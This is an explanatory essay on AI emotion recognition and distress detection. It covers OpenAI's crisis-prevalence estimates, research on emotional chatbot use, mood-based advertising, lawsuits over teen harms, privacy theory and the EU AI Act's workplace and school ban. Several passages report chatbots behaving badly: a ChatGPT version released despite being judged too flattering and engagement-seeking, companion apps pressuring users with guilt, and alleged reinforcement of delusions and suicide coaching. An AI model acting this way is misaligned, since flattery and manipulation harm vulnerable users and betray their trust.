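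These limits protect teenagers who have good reason to fear their parents, but they also mean the system can miss teenagers with distant or distracted parents, who may need it most. For adults, part of the difficulty is the design. Chatterjee (2026), in *NPR looked for ChatGPT's new crisis feature. It's hard to find*, reports that setting up a Trusted Contact may be challenging for someone in crisis. The contact must also accept an invitation before the feature works, so it is mainly useful to people who plan ahead.

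Parents may not receive an alert even when everything is set up. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covers a report that found such failures. When OpenAI introduced the teenage mode, Torney and Radesky, in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, asked for evidence that its protections work. It would be especially useful to know how quickly alerts arrive and how often the system misses a teenager in danger.

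The software may also do better with explicit statements than with vaguer signs of illness. Common Sense Media (2025) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI, and found that they had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently failed to recognise other mental health conditions that affect teenagers. All four companies have released newer models since then. But a teenager with an eating disorder may still describe it as an interest in healthy eating, and a model that accepts that description will help with the meal plan.

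### How many users seem to be in distress?

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) contains the best-known estimates of distress among chatbot users. The company wrote detailed guides to the signs of three problems and estimated how often those signs appeared in real conversations. The last column shows OpenAI's percentages applied to the roughly 800 million people who used ChatGPT each week at the time.

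| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Approximate users per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several signs, so adding up the rows would give too high a total. The two suicide figures are also defined differently. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

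These are estimates of what people wrote, and OpenAI didn't check them against clinical assessments of the users. It acknowledged that finding a useful share of such rare conversations means accepting some false positives. Even tiny error rates can change the totals a great deal:

share flagged = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)

If the software flagged 0.15% of users, caught 80% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else, the true share would be about 0.125%, or 1 million people. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% instead, the true share would be about 0.06%, or 500,000 people. One more false alarm per 2,000 users would halve the estimate. OpenAI didn't publish the recall or the false positive rate, or explain whether it had corrected for errors.

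The estimates could also understate how many users are suicidal. About 5% of American adults report having seriously considered suicide in the past year. Many of them will use ChatGPT for things like recipes and spreadsheets without mentioning suicidal thoughts, so no classifier can count them.

OpenAI also had clinicians judge whether more than 1,800 replies from its models were desirable. The clinicians agreed with one another 71 to 77% of the time, which OpenAI described as fair reliability. Because they weren't judging whether the user was suicidal or psychotic, this figure doesn't show how accurate the estimates of distress are. Neither does OpenAI's claim that the new model gave 65 to 80% fewer unsatisfactory replies.

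OpenAI didn't update the three percentages in its 2026 posts on Trusted Contact, safety summaries and the teenage mode. It had warned in 2025 that it might revise its methods and that later figures might not be comparable. The detection system has changed considerably, but without comparable new figures we can't tell whether distress among ChatGPT's users has become more or less common.

### Studies of emotional use

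Two studies from 2025 examined ordinary emotional use as well as crises. For the first, a collaboration with the MIT Media Lab, OpenAI ran emotion-related classifiers over nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions. The researchers also surveyed more than 4,000 users and ran a four-week experiment with 981 people.

Signs of emotional engagement were rare in most conversations and concentrated in a small group of heavy users. In the experiment, people who used ChatGPT more each day also tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of conversation and whether people typed or spoke, but not how much they used ChatGPT, so heavy use may have made people lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more.

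Anthropic studied about 4.5 million conversations with Claude and classified 2.9% of them as affective, meaning the user sought emotional support, advice or companionship. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations. Users' language tended to become slightly more positive during a conversation. Anthropic cautioned that it measured only the emotion expressed within a single chat, so the result doesn't show a lasting effect on mood.

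These small shares of conversations are compatible with Pew's figure of 12% of teenagers, because Pew counted anyone who had ever used a chatbot for support. If five of a person's 200 conversations in a year are about a break-up, only 2.5% are emotional, but those five may matter most to that person.

Both companies tried to get these results without employees reading the conversations. OpenAI's classifiers ran automatically, and the researchers used only the totals. Anthropic used a tool called Clio, in which one model summarises each conversation without identifying details and software groups similar summaries, so that researchers see only the groups. These methods protect users' privacy from employees, but software still had to classify each conversation as emotional or not. A company that can do this for a study could also attach the result to a user's account.

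### Do moods shape advertising or engagement?

The evidence on mood-based advertising consists mostly of allegations and denials. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company had let advertisers know when teenagers felt worthless or depressed. She said a girl who deleted a selfie, for example, might see an ad for a beauty product. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her testimony as false. Proof would require ad records showing which signals the company used to choose who saw each ad.

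An advertising system can exploit users' moods without labeling their emotions. If people who post at 3 a.m. buy more comfort food or sleeping aids, software that learns which users click on which ads might show them more ads for those products, even though nobody at the company asked it to detect insomnia or sadness. Banning a category called "insecure" wouldn't prevent this.

Chatbots give advertisers' software much more information about users. Since December 2025, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI assistant in many countries to choose which ads and posts to show them. The company said it wouldn't use conversations about health or several other sensitive subjects to target ads. That exclusion probably covers "I think I'm depressed", but it is less clear whether it covers "I'm so tired of my job", which could be useful to a recruitment firm or a travel agent.

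OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised to keep them away from conversations about mental health and from users it believes are under 18. To keep that promise, its software has to recognise when a conversation is about mental health. The same kind of inference can be used to shield a vulnerable person from ads or to target that person with them, and outsiders can't easily check which is happening. There is no public evidence that OpenAI sells mood scores to advertisers.

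There is better evidence that pursuing engagement can produce an emotionally harmful chatbot. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* describes how OpenAI tested a 2025 version of ChatGPT known internally as HH. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone thought HH was too eager to prolong conversations and flatter the user. OpenAI gave more weight to HH's performance metrics and released it, then withdrew it within days after users complained. If people prefer replies that agree with them and the company trains or selects models by those preferences, the model will become more agreeable, even if the company never scores anyone's mood.

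Researchers at Harvard Business School found that popular companion apps answered about four in ten farewells with emotional pressure, such as guilt or hints about what the user would miss. By contrast, OpenAI now tells its model not to encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings when talking with teenagers. A classifier that detects emotional attachment could help OpenAI enforce this rule, but a less scrupulous company could use it to find the users who would stay longest.

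### Blame for missing a crisis, and for watching

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents' lawsuit alleges that OpenAI's software had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week, but the family says no human stepped in. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

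If the family's figures are right, even a very strict threshold would have produced 23 alerts, so better detection would have made little difference. The important factor was what the company did after its software flagged a problem, as with the account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

Eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists them as Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They argue that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks. Iowa also alleges that the chatbot coached people to kill themselves, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). Florida had sued in June and British Columbia in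 September, and OpenAI also faces dozens of private lawsuits.

OpenAI replied that it has already built protections for children and will keep improving them. It also said that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and mostly use it for learning and practical tasks. But the lawsuits concern the small group who use it very differently, so an average doesn't rebut the complaint. The states still have to prove that ChatGPT harmed people who may already have been ill when they turned to it.

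The lawsuits give companies a strong reason to watch more closely. Like many critics, Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) contrasts ChatGPT, which didn't report a suicidal user, with a human therapist, who would have had to. But a therapist knows the client, can ask what they meant and reports one person at a time. If OpenAI's reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 1.2 million weekly users in its 2025 estimate, they would need 100,000 hours a week, the work of about 2,500 full-time staff. OpenAI describes a small team, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a tiny group of reviewers couldn't keep up and that one of them felt as if she read people's diaries for a living.

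Each additional reviewer is another stranger reading those diaries. According to Levy, Arizona's complaint objects both that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and that it sometimes discourages them from telling their parents. A company could address the first objection by collecting less information and the second by telling parents more, but to tell parents more, it would have to analyse what the teenagers wrote.

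People at these companies also read chats for reasons unrelated to emergencies. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real conversations and rate ChatGPT's replies. Part of their job is to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, one of the faults the states are suing over. The contractors don't see usernames, and OpenAI tries to remove personal details first, but it admits some get through. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

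## What harm does emotional monitoring do, and would better accuracy prevent it?

OpenAI's contractors read what users typed. Emotion recognition adds a claim about users' state of mind that they didn't write themselves, and the usual ways of keeping information private work poorly against such claims.

People protect their feelings mostly by choosing whom to tell, what to leave out and how to word the rest. Suppose the office worker messages a friend in another department over the company chat: "Can't do Thursday, hospital with Mum again. I'll live." She has mentioned the appointment but made light of it. If the company's software scores the message as highly distressed, the company has a record of distress she chose not to express.

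Writing more carefully wouldn't help a user much, because she can't tell what a message reveals. That depends on the software and on what other data about her it can compare the message with. A newer model may be able to interpret a chat that no program could in 2020, and deleting a message doesn't necessarily delete the emotion score assigned to it. If the score is wrong, the company has a false claim about her state of mind that she never made and may never see.

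### Contextual integrity

The worker was willing to share the message with somebody, so it is hard to object to the monitoring on the grounds that the message was secret. The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity offers a different objection, that information should flow by the norms of the setting it came from. In *Emotional privacy*, her doctoral dissertation in philosophy at Leiden University, Prégent (2026) explains that these norms cover the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is passed on. When the worker's message reaches her employer, all of these change except the person it is about.

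| Element | Message to the friend | Same message in the employer's system |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The worker | The chat software |
| Subject | The worker and her mother | The worker and her mother |
| Recipient | One friend | An analyst, perhaps a manager |
| Type of information | An appointment and a joke | A distress score |
| Terms | In confidence | Automatic collection under company policy |

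A departure from the norms is only a warning. The next step is to ask whether the new flow serves the values and purposes of the setting at least as well as the old one did. The employer might say it does, because early support keeps people well. The worker might answer that colleagues will stop confiding in each other. The theory identifies what to compare, but deciding which of them is right requires evidence on both points.

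Prégent criticises the theory for relying on established norms. If companies score messages for ten years, scoring becomes the norm, and the first step no longer flags it. The theory also gives little guidance where norms are vague, as between friends, or disputed, as with the privacy of politicians.

### What people say about it

Andalibi and Buss (2020), in *The Human in Emotion Recognition on Social Media*, interviewed 13 American adults for an average of 106 minutes each. All had posted about both good and bad experiences in the past year, such as a new job or the end of a relationship. Andalibi and Buss asked them to imagine that the platform had used their data to infer how they felt.

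Most participants reacted badly. One compared it to having cameras in the house. Some objected more to predictions of future feelings than to detection of current ones, and one pointed out that she couldn't predict her own. Another worried that a machine's guess could become an "emotion of record" about someone who had expressed nothing. Four were less troubled, some because they assumed this happened all the time or because they posted nothing controversial.

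For some participants, whether emotion detection was acceptable depended on how the result was used, while others considered any detection an invasion of privacy. A sample of thirteen people is too small to show how common either view is, and this one included only one man and few people without a college education.

Andalibi and Buss also cite an older but more representative UK survey. About 51% of respondents were uncomfortable with emotion recognition, 31% were comfortable if the data were anonymous, and only 8% were comfortable even if the results were linked to them personally. An alert about a named pupil or employee links the result to that person, which only the 8% accepted. Opinion may have shifted since then, because many people now discuss their feelings with chatbots.

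Roemmich and Andalibi's *Emotion Inferences in the Workplace and Healthcare*, a manuscript under review, tested the effect of purpose directly with a factorial vignette survey. This method presents short scenarios and systematically varies their details to show which ones change people's judgements. The 56 scenarios combined two settings (work and healthcare), two kinds of data (images or video, and speech or text) and 14 purposes, such as diagnosis or preventing harm. One sample of 300 people was representative of US adults by sex, age and race. The other sample of 385 people was made up of people of colour, people of minority genders and people with mental illness.

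Participants generally judged the scenarios unfavourably, even though every scenario assumed consent and confidentiality. Their judgements varied considerably with purpose. At work, they were more positive about mental health support for groups, better mental health resources for the organisation and workplace safety, but more negative about medical diagnosis by an employer. In healthcare, they judged all but one of the purposes more negatively, including some that fit the ordinary goals of medicine. Roemmich and Andalibi therefore propose adding purpose to contextual integrity as a sixth element.

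Participants in the second sample were more concerned about privacy, but also more positive about uses that could improve support or access to care. Someone who has struggled to get treatment may want a system to detect their distress, and may also have good reason to fear what an employer would do with the result.

In written answers to the same survey, participants recognised the promised benefits but feared that the technology could worsen the problems it was meant to solve. A wellbeing programme that scores messages for stress, for example, could itself add to employees' stress. Participants were reacting to imagined systems, and might feel differently about a real one that had helped them. The manuscript also contradicts itself about whether people objected more to inferences from faces or to those from speech and text, so it is unclear how text monitoring compares.

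### Harm from wrong answers and from right ones

Errors cause harm when somebody acts on them. A pupil may face questioning about a joke, or an employee may lose a project because the software marked her as burnt out. Such labels are unusually hard to contest because no document can show that she wasn't miserable on a given day, whereas minutes can show that she attended a meeting. Her own account is the best evidence available, but an organisation that uses such software probably doesn't trust employees' accounts of how they feel.

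Contesting the label can also force the worker to reveal what she wanted to keep private. To explain that "hospital again" concerned her mother, she has to tell her manager about her mother. If the label suggests mental illness, people may be less inclined to believe her. Karizat, Vinson and colleagues (2024) analysed 58 US patent applications for technology to monitor emotions or mental health in *Patent Applications as Glimpses into the Sociotechnical Imaginary*. They argue that the applications portray people with mental health conditions as unpredictable and unable to make their own decisions. A manager who shares that view may interpret the worker's denial that anything is wrong as another symptom.

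Better software would prevent many of these mistakes, but it wouldn't prevent the harms that come from correct results, and it would make some of those worse. The worker's distress could be real and still be none of her manager's business. A company that knows when someone is low can choose that moment to sell them something. One of Andalibi and Buss's participants worried about advertisers showing expensive products to people who felt vulnerable. Another, who had depression, feared a feedback loop in which a platform detected that she read depressing articles and showed her more of them.

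Discrimination is the clearest example of a harm that better accuracy can reduce for some people and increase for others. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, 500 of them depressed, software with a recall of 76% and a specificity of 80% flagged 380 depressed people and 1,900 who were not depressed. If recall rose to 95% and specificity to 99%, it would flag 475 depressed people and 95 who were not.

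If everyone flagged gets a confidential offer of treatment, the better software is an improvement in every respect. But if an employer secretly uses the flags to decide whom not to promote, the better software spares 1,805 people who aren't depressed and exposes 95 more who are. The total number harmed falls from 2,280 to 570, which is a real gain, but more than four in five of those harmed are now depressed. The practice also becomes more attractive to the employer, who mistakenly passes over 95 healthy candidates instead of 1,900.

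Employers and platforms can also reuse a correct result for a purpose they didn't mention when they collected the text. For example, a company could use a score it created to plan wellbeing support to choose whom to make redundant. *A Duty of Loyalty for Emotion Data* (2025), a book chapter, argues that companies find such data irresistible and that the law has left people open to exploitation. Leaks are a further risk, as the accidental release of student documents in Vancouver showed. If an employer learns of someone's past suicidal crisis through a leak, that person can't undo the damage the way they could change a leaked password.

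### Does fear of being read stop people seeking help?

People who expect software to judge their mood may stop writing about it. Many of Andalibi and Buss's participants said they would post less, post more vaguely or leave the platform. "I'd probably post more vague things," one said, adding that they might try to game the algorithm. About half of monitored students also weren't comfortable expressing their true thoughts online. Given both findings, monitoring probably deters some people from writing openly.

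But none of these studies measured what people did. Andalibi and Buss warn that people may not act as they say they will. Their participants already believed social media offered little privacy but posted about painful experiences anyway because they valued contact with friends. The evidence that monitoring keeps people from a doctor, a counsellor or a helpline is even weaker, because neither the interviews nor the student survey tracked who sought help. Some people may even write more openly if they hope someone will notice.

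Even moderate deterrence would matter. Suppose 100 people in distress would normally write about it, and software detects 76 of them. If 25 of the 100 stop writing, the software detects 57 at the same recall. The friends of those 25 also lose the chance to notice their distress, which may be the greater loss. Andalibi and Buss point out that marginalised people sometimes depend on social media for support they can't find elsewhere.

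A platform could measure how knowing about emotional monitoring affects users by telling a random half of consenting users that it scans for distress, then comparing how often each half writes about their feelings or contacts a helpline. The other half would have to know that they might not learn about the scanning until later, which would probably reduce the measured difference between the groups.

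### The argument that accuracy makes things worse

Prégent sets bias and error aside and asks what would happen if emotion recognition worked perfectly, whereas most criticism of the technology is that it doesn't work well enough. In a list of propositions accompanying *Emotional privacy*, she writes that the ethical risks stem primarily from the technology's potential future accuracy rather than its current mistakes.

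The argument in *Technosocial risks of 'ideal' emotion recognition technologies* (Prégent, 2026) starts from what people do when they express emotions. Besides reporting how they feel, they apologise, reassure, encourage and keep the peace. Prégent gives the example of someone who is still irritated but apologises, determined to get over it. The apology commits the speaker to a change of attitude before their feelings have changed. It can succeed because the listener can't see the irritation and has to judge the apology by the words, the relationship and what the speaker does next.

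If someone apologized while still irritated, a flawless system would show the listener "irritation", and the listener would probably judge the apology by whether it matched the reading. The same could happen to a frightened parent who comforts a child, or a frustrated teacher who speaks gently to a struggling pupil. A system that people knew to be unreliable would do less of this damage because they could ignore it. The more accurate the system became, the more authority its readings would have over what people say and do.

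Prégent argues that emotional monitoring puts emotional privacy at risk, meaning the ability to manage how easily others can read our emotions. On her account, a violation occurs only when a person can no longer meaningfully manage what their expressions reveal. She doesn't claim that people have a right never to be understood against their will. Friends often notice blushes and sighs, and social life depends on it.

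Universiteit Leiden's *What would happen to human interaction if AI could read our emotions?* (2026) describes Prégent's best-known example, a surgeon whom a system flags as emotionally unstable. The surgeon's marriage is breaking up and she is anxious about a child. Her employer stops her from operating, although she has kept both troubles out of her work and insists that she can do the job.

In the dissertation, the system locks the surgeon, Marie, out of signing pre-operative orders. A screen reads "Not emotionally ready to proceed" while nurses and doctors look on, and the hospital books her a compulsory talk about her wellbeing. Marie is known for her composure, but her colleagues now see her calm as fake. The system has correctly detected her distress, and in doing so has destroyed the separation she kept between family life and work.

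The example involves more than emotion recognition, though, because "distressed" describes Marie's feelings, while "not ready to proceed" is a judgement about her ability to operate. To support that judgement, the hospital would need evidence that surgeons in her state make more mistakes, which even perfect emotion recognition wouldn't provide. If she can operate safely, the judgement is wrong, and part of the harm comes from an error after all. If she can't, her patients have a strong claim to protection, but the hospital still wouldn't have to show the result to everyone on the ward.

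Another objection is that perfect recognition might not change social life. The philosopher Jesper Ryberg has asked why a street camera should violate anyone's privacy if a neighbour watching from a window doesn't, and one could similarly ask why software should be worse than a perceptive friend. Prégent replies that a friend's reading is uncertain and open to correction, and that many small improvements can eventually create a different practice, as when mobile phones became smartphones. This is plausible, but she assumes that a fully functional system is a different practice by definition, so her argument can't be used to identify which real products have changed the practice.

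People might also adapt. We already know that shop assistants don't always mean their smiles, and we still respond well to them. Prégent answers that new customs couldn't replace the old ones, because people would lose the chance to commit to an attitude before they fully feel it. I expect some practices would survive better than others. Customers can tolerate a general suspicion that politeness is routine, but a bereaved family would find it harder to accept a minister's apology while their phones displayed "remorse (10%)", as in another of Prégent's scenarios.

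The argument applies less directly to text, because Prégent is mainly concerned with systems that analyse faces, voices and bodies, often in real time. Writers can revise a message before sending it, and the text doesn't record their heartbeat or a tremble in their voice. The tests against writers' own labels also suggest that any software can learn only so much from a few words. Her concerns apply more strongly to a chatbot's long record of what someone has confided, or to years of workplace chat, where much of what a person leaves out of one message may appear in another.

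### Missed suffering is also a harm

Protecting people from emotional monitoring can leave some of them without help they need but don't ask for. In the depression example, the weaker software missed 120 of the 500 depressed people and the better software missed 25. If good treatment is available and the people flagged want it, the better software gets help to 95 more people. Someone who objects to all detection has to accept that some of those people will stay ill for longer.

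In the patent applications that Karizat and colleagues studied, inventors claim that emotion recognition can provide more accurate data, improve care, help patients communicate with clinicians, regulate emotions and prevent harm. These are hopes, since US law doesn't require applicants to prove that their inventions work as described. Karizat and colleagues instead expect intensive surveillance and more emphasis on individual responsibility than on the social causes of distress.

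Prégent herself offers a more convincing case, that of people with advanced dementia. They may be unable to say that they are in pain or afraid, and a reliable system could prompt staff to comfort or examine them sooner. Universiteit Leiden adds that the technology could help detect neurological disorders early and help people who find emotions hard to recognise. A resident who can't describe her pain gains much more from being understood than Marie does, and is less able to manage her expressions.

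Healthy adults may also want the result for themselves. Someone with recurrent depression might ask software to compare this month's diary with last month's and warn her if the new entries resemble the start of an earlier episode. She can disagree with the warning, and nobody else needs to see it. If she consents, it is hard to see how greater accuracy would wrong her.

### Who controls the result

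These cases differ mainly in who gets the result and what they can do with it. The effects below are judgements about typical uses, so a badly designed diary or a well-regulated employer could be an exception.

| Use | Who gets the result | What they can do with it | Likely effect of better accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private mood diary | The user | Reflect, ignore it, delete it, share it | Mostly helpful |
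| Dementia care | Care staff | Comfort or examine the resident | Mostly helpful |
| Private offer of help on a platform | The user and the company | The user can decline, but the company may keep the score | Helpful unless the company reuses the score |
| Scores for individual employees | A manager | Reduce a workload or block a promotion | Fewer mistakes, more effective discrimination |
| Advertising timed to mood | The company | Sell to people when they are low | More effective manipulation |

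Consent is part of control but doesn't guarantee it. In another of Prégent's scenarios, Alfred wears glasses and a watch that measure his emotions to help him manage his stress. At dinner, his phone displays "arousal spike (87%)" while a friend's spouse is talking, and two other guests see it. Alfred agreed to the monitoring, but he lost control of the result. As a modest fix, Prégent suggests letting him look up his results privately and turn off the notifications.

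An employee who refuses monitoring may lose her job or her manager's goodwill. Prégent identifies another problem that would remain even if employees could refuse without penalty. Marie, a surgeon in a custody dispute, might agree to be monitored in her role as a surgeon, but the system can't separate that role from the rest of her life. Consent works better for a limited disclosure on a particular occasion, and Prégent thinks a short airport security check might qualify. Text also usually involves other people. The office worker can't consent for the friend who replies or for the mother in hospital.

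Prégent therefore puts more weight on what institutions may do with the results than on permission to collect the data. She would keep emotion readings out of performance reviews, disciplinary procedures and judgements about sincerity. At Marie's hospital, she would replace the public alert with a confidential check unless the hospital could show that only the public alert kept patients safe. These limits would protect people whether or not the readings were accurate, so employees wouldn't have to prove a score wrong to stop their manager using it.

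Leaving the user in control can fail in the most urgent cases, because someone who is planning suicide may well dismiss a private message offering help. Telling another person might save the user's life, but it overrides what they wanted. Telling a nurse who can assess the danger and has a duty of confidentiality takes away much less of the user's privacy than telling a manager. Better accuracy clearly helps here, because every false alarm takes control away from someone who was in no danger.

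## Which kinds of emotion recognition are banned at work and in schools?

Workers and pupils can rarely refuse monitoring without consequences, so some lawmakers have banned emotion recognition at work or in schools, even when people agree to it. The main bans are in Article 5(1)(f) of the European Union's AI Act, California's AB 1883 and the EU's Platform Work Directive.

As the European Commission interprets it, the AI Act's ban doesn't cover software that scores the mood of chat messages. AB 1883 appears to cover such software, but only when it is used on employees. The Platform Work Directive clearly covers it, but only for people who get their work through platforms such as Uber and Deliveroo.

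### The EU's ban and its reasons

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(f) has forbidden companies to sell AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, and forbidden employers and schools to use them. The article's only exceptions are for medical and safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts.

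The reasons for the ban are in recital 44, one of the numbered explanations that precede the Act's articles. The way people express an emotion varies across cultures and situations, and even within one person. According to the recital, systems that claim to recognise emotions therefore have limited reliability, aren't specific enough and are hard to apply beyond the setting they were built for. They can also discriminate and intrude on people's rights, which is worse where one side has power over the other. Better technology could fix the reliability problems, but it wouldn't remove the imbalance of power.

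In its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the European Commission interprets the ban to cover cases where somebody sells, deploys or uses an AI system that infers emotions in a workplace or an educational institution, and neither exception applies. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle what the Act means.

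The Commission interprets "workplace" broadly to include offices, shops, cars and virtual spaces. The ban protects contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. Education includes public and private institutions at every level, online teaching and admissions tests. Someone may choose to learn a language with an app that reads emotions, but a school can't require its students to use it.

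The ban doesn't cover customers. A call centre may use voice analysis to detect a customer's anger, for example to help the agent cope, but it may not use webcams and voice analysis to track its agents' anger.

The ban also covers only software that infers an emotion, not software that just detects a visible sign of one. A broadcaster may use software to count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera, but the ban applies if the software infers that they are happy. By the same logic, Burger King's headset assistant, which listens for polite phrases, probably wouldn't count as emotion recognition. Pain and fatigue don't count as emotions, so MetLife's call-centre software might be legal in Europe when it shows a coffee cup to agents who sound tired. If it also judged whether they sounded irritated, that function would be illegal.

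The Commission's guidelines allow emotion recognition for personal training, such as coaching a call-centre agent or rehearsing a role play with student actors, as long as the results can't affect promotion or grades. This is more lenient than the law itself, since Article 5(1)(f) contains no such exception.

### Why the ban covers typing rhythm but not text

The Commission reads the ban as covering only emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Article 5(1)(f), which sets out the ban, doesn't mention biometric data. It refers to AI systems that "infer emotions of a natural person", which could easily include software that labels a worker's emails as angry. But Article 3(39) defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions from biometric data, and the Commission argues that, for consistency, the ban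 should have a similar scope to the Act's other rules on emotion recognition.

Under the guidelines, for example, the ban covers software that infers emotions from keystrokes but not software that infers them from written text to define the style or tone of an article.

The second example is easy because rating an article's tone needn't involve judging its author's feelings. A manager's mood score for one employee, based on their messages, is much closer to the concerns in recital 44. But the Commission excludes the article because text isn't biometric data, and the employee's messages are text too. Elsewhere the guidelines exclude all systems that infer emotions or sentiments from non-biometric data, without mentioning articles.

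When the office worker types "great, another Monday, I'm dead", her employer can score the words for sadness without breaching Article 5(1)(f), as the Commission reads it. The ban would apply if the software also inferred from her typing rhythm that she was upset, or if she said the sentence in a video meeting and software judged her mood from her voice. If the software only transcribed the meeting and scored the transcript, the employer could argue that it had used her words and not her voice. The Commission's example of video calls concerns voice and images, so it doesn't settle whether the ban covers transcripts.

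A worker might argue that writing style is a behavioural characteristic, which would make some text analysis biometric. This is hard to argue under the guidelines, because they describe behavioural biometrics as movements, gestures and motor skills, such as how a person walks or how their fingers touch a keyboard, and word choice doesn't fit that description.

A court could still reject the Commission's limit. The legislators had a defined term available and didn't use it in Article 5(1)(f), and the concerns about unreliable judgements and unequal power also apply to text. But recital 44 describes the danger in terms of inferences from biometric data. A wider ban would also fit oddly with the rest of the Act, which classes biometric emotion recognition outside workplaces and schools as high-risk but doesn't do the same for emotion recognition from text. A shop would then face no special emotion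 rules when using chat software on customers' messages, but would be completely banned from using the same software on staff. The Commission's reading therefore seems more likely to survive, though an employer that relies on it takes some risk.

There are good practical reasons for a narrower rule on text. Language models take tone into account in many routine tasks, such as summarising a complaint or looking for harassment, and a broad ban could leave employers unsure which of these uses are still allowed. People also have more control over their wording than over their voice. These reasons give weaker support for having no ban at all on scoring an individual worker's mood from messages.

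The ban could also be narrower than the Commission thinks. EU data protection law counts data as biometric only if they allow or confirm the unique identification of a person. The AI Act's definition leaves this condition out, and the Commission follows the AI Act. According to *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis by the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, the Commission seems to have disregarded recital 14, under which "biometric data" should be interpreted in light of data protection law. If a court required unique identification, an employer might be allowed to infer stress from typing data too crude to identify anyone.

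### Burnout in a voice and burnout in a chat

The exclusion of text from the ban matters a lot for software that looks for illness, because the Commission interprets the medical exception narrowly. Therapeutic uses must involve medical devices with a CE mark, the label for products that meet EU requirements. General monitoring of wellbeing or stress doesn't qualify. For example, the Commission says that a system for detecting burnout or depression at work or in education remains prohibited.

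Suppose a company wants to find employees who are close to burnout. Using software to detect a flat, slow voice in their calls would violate Article 5(1)(f) and risk a very large fine. The article doesn't apply to software that detects exhausted or hopeless wording in their chats, though other laws may. The company would reach the same conclusion about the same people either way, with the same risk of being wrong, and a manager could use either result to block a promotion. The ban may therefore encourage employers to infer emotions from text instead of voice.

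The burnout example is hard to reconcile with the guidelines' statement that identifying whether a person is sick isn't emotion recognition. A vendor might argue that its voice test detects depression, which is an illness, rather than an emotion. But the Commission names depression, so that argument would probably fail with any authority that follows the guidelines.

The safety exception covers only threats to life and health, so an employer can't use it to look for thieves. Employers may measure stress in people who work with dangerous machines or chemicals if their stress would create a specific danger, but may not use the data to judge their performance. Any use under the safety or medical exception must be strictly necessary and limited in time and scale, and the employer should check whether something less intrusive would work. The Commission suggests getting a written expert opinion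 beforehand. The medical uses it accepts include tools that assist autistic employees and students or improve accessibility for people who are blind or deaf.

A European school that wanted to detect suicidal pupils from their voices would have to stay within these limits. It wouldn't need an exception from this ban to scan pupils' essays and emails for the same purpose, as American monitoring products do.

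Article 2(11) of the Act lets national governments keep or introduce laws on employers' use of AI that protect workers more than the Act does, and the Commission says collective agreements may also give workers more protection. A country could use this provision to ban employers from scoring workers' moods based on their chat messages. The provision covers only workers, so it wouldn't support a similar national ban for pupils.

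### Intentions, moods and secondary functions

Employers and schools often care more about what people will do than about how they feel. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions, whereas the Act's definition of an emotion recognition system also includes intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the ban seems to leave intentions out. One of its examples is software that detects from an employee's face in video calls that they intend to resign.

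The European Commission takes a different view. It says the ban covers systems that identify or infer "emotions or intentions", and it reads both words broadly. The Dutch data protection authority also includes intentions. But the Commission doesn't define an intention, and its closest example, a system that infers from voice or gestures that a student is furious and about to become violent, combines an intention with an emotion. The software that predicts a resignation without labelling any feeling is a harder case, because the article's wording gives the employer a reasonable defence.

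The Forum also finds it unclear whether the ban covers moods. A vendor could say that its product detects a low mood, not an emotion. But the Commission says that companies can't avoid the ban by calling the result an attitude, so it would presumably treat "low mood" the same way as "angry attitude".

Other products infer emotions only as a secondary function. The Forum asks whether the ban covers a program that mainly transcribes meetings but can also infer emotions, or one that identifies emotions while monitoring an exam. The guidelines are fairly clear that a school may track students' eyes to catch cheating, but not if the system also detects that they are anxious.

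It is less clear whether the ban applies to a vendor whose customers have switched the emotion feature off. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that putting a product on the market may trigger the ban if the product can infer emotions. Vendors would then have to remove the feature from the versions they sell to European workplaces and schools. Inferring emotions from text wouldn't raise this problem, so a transcription program could keep a sentiment score based only on the words.

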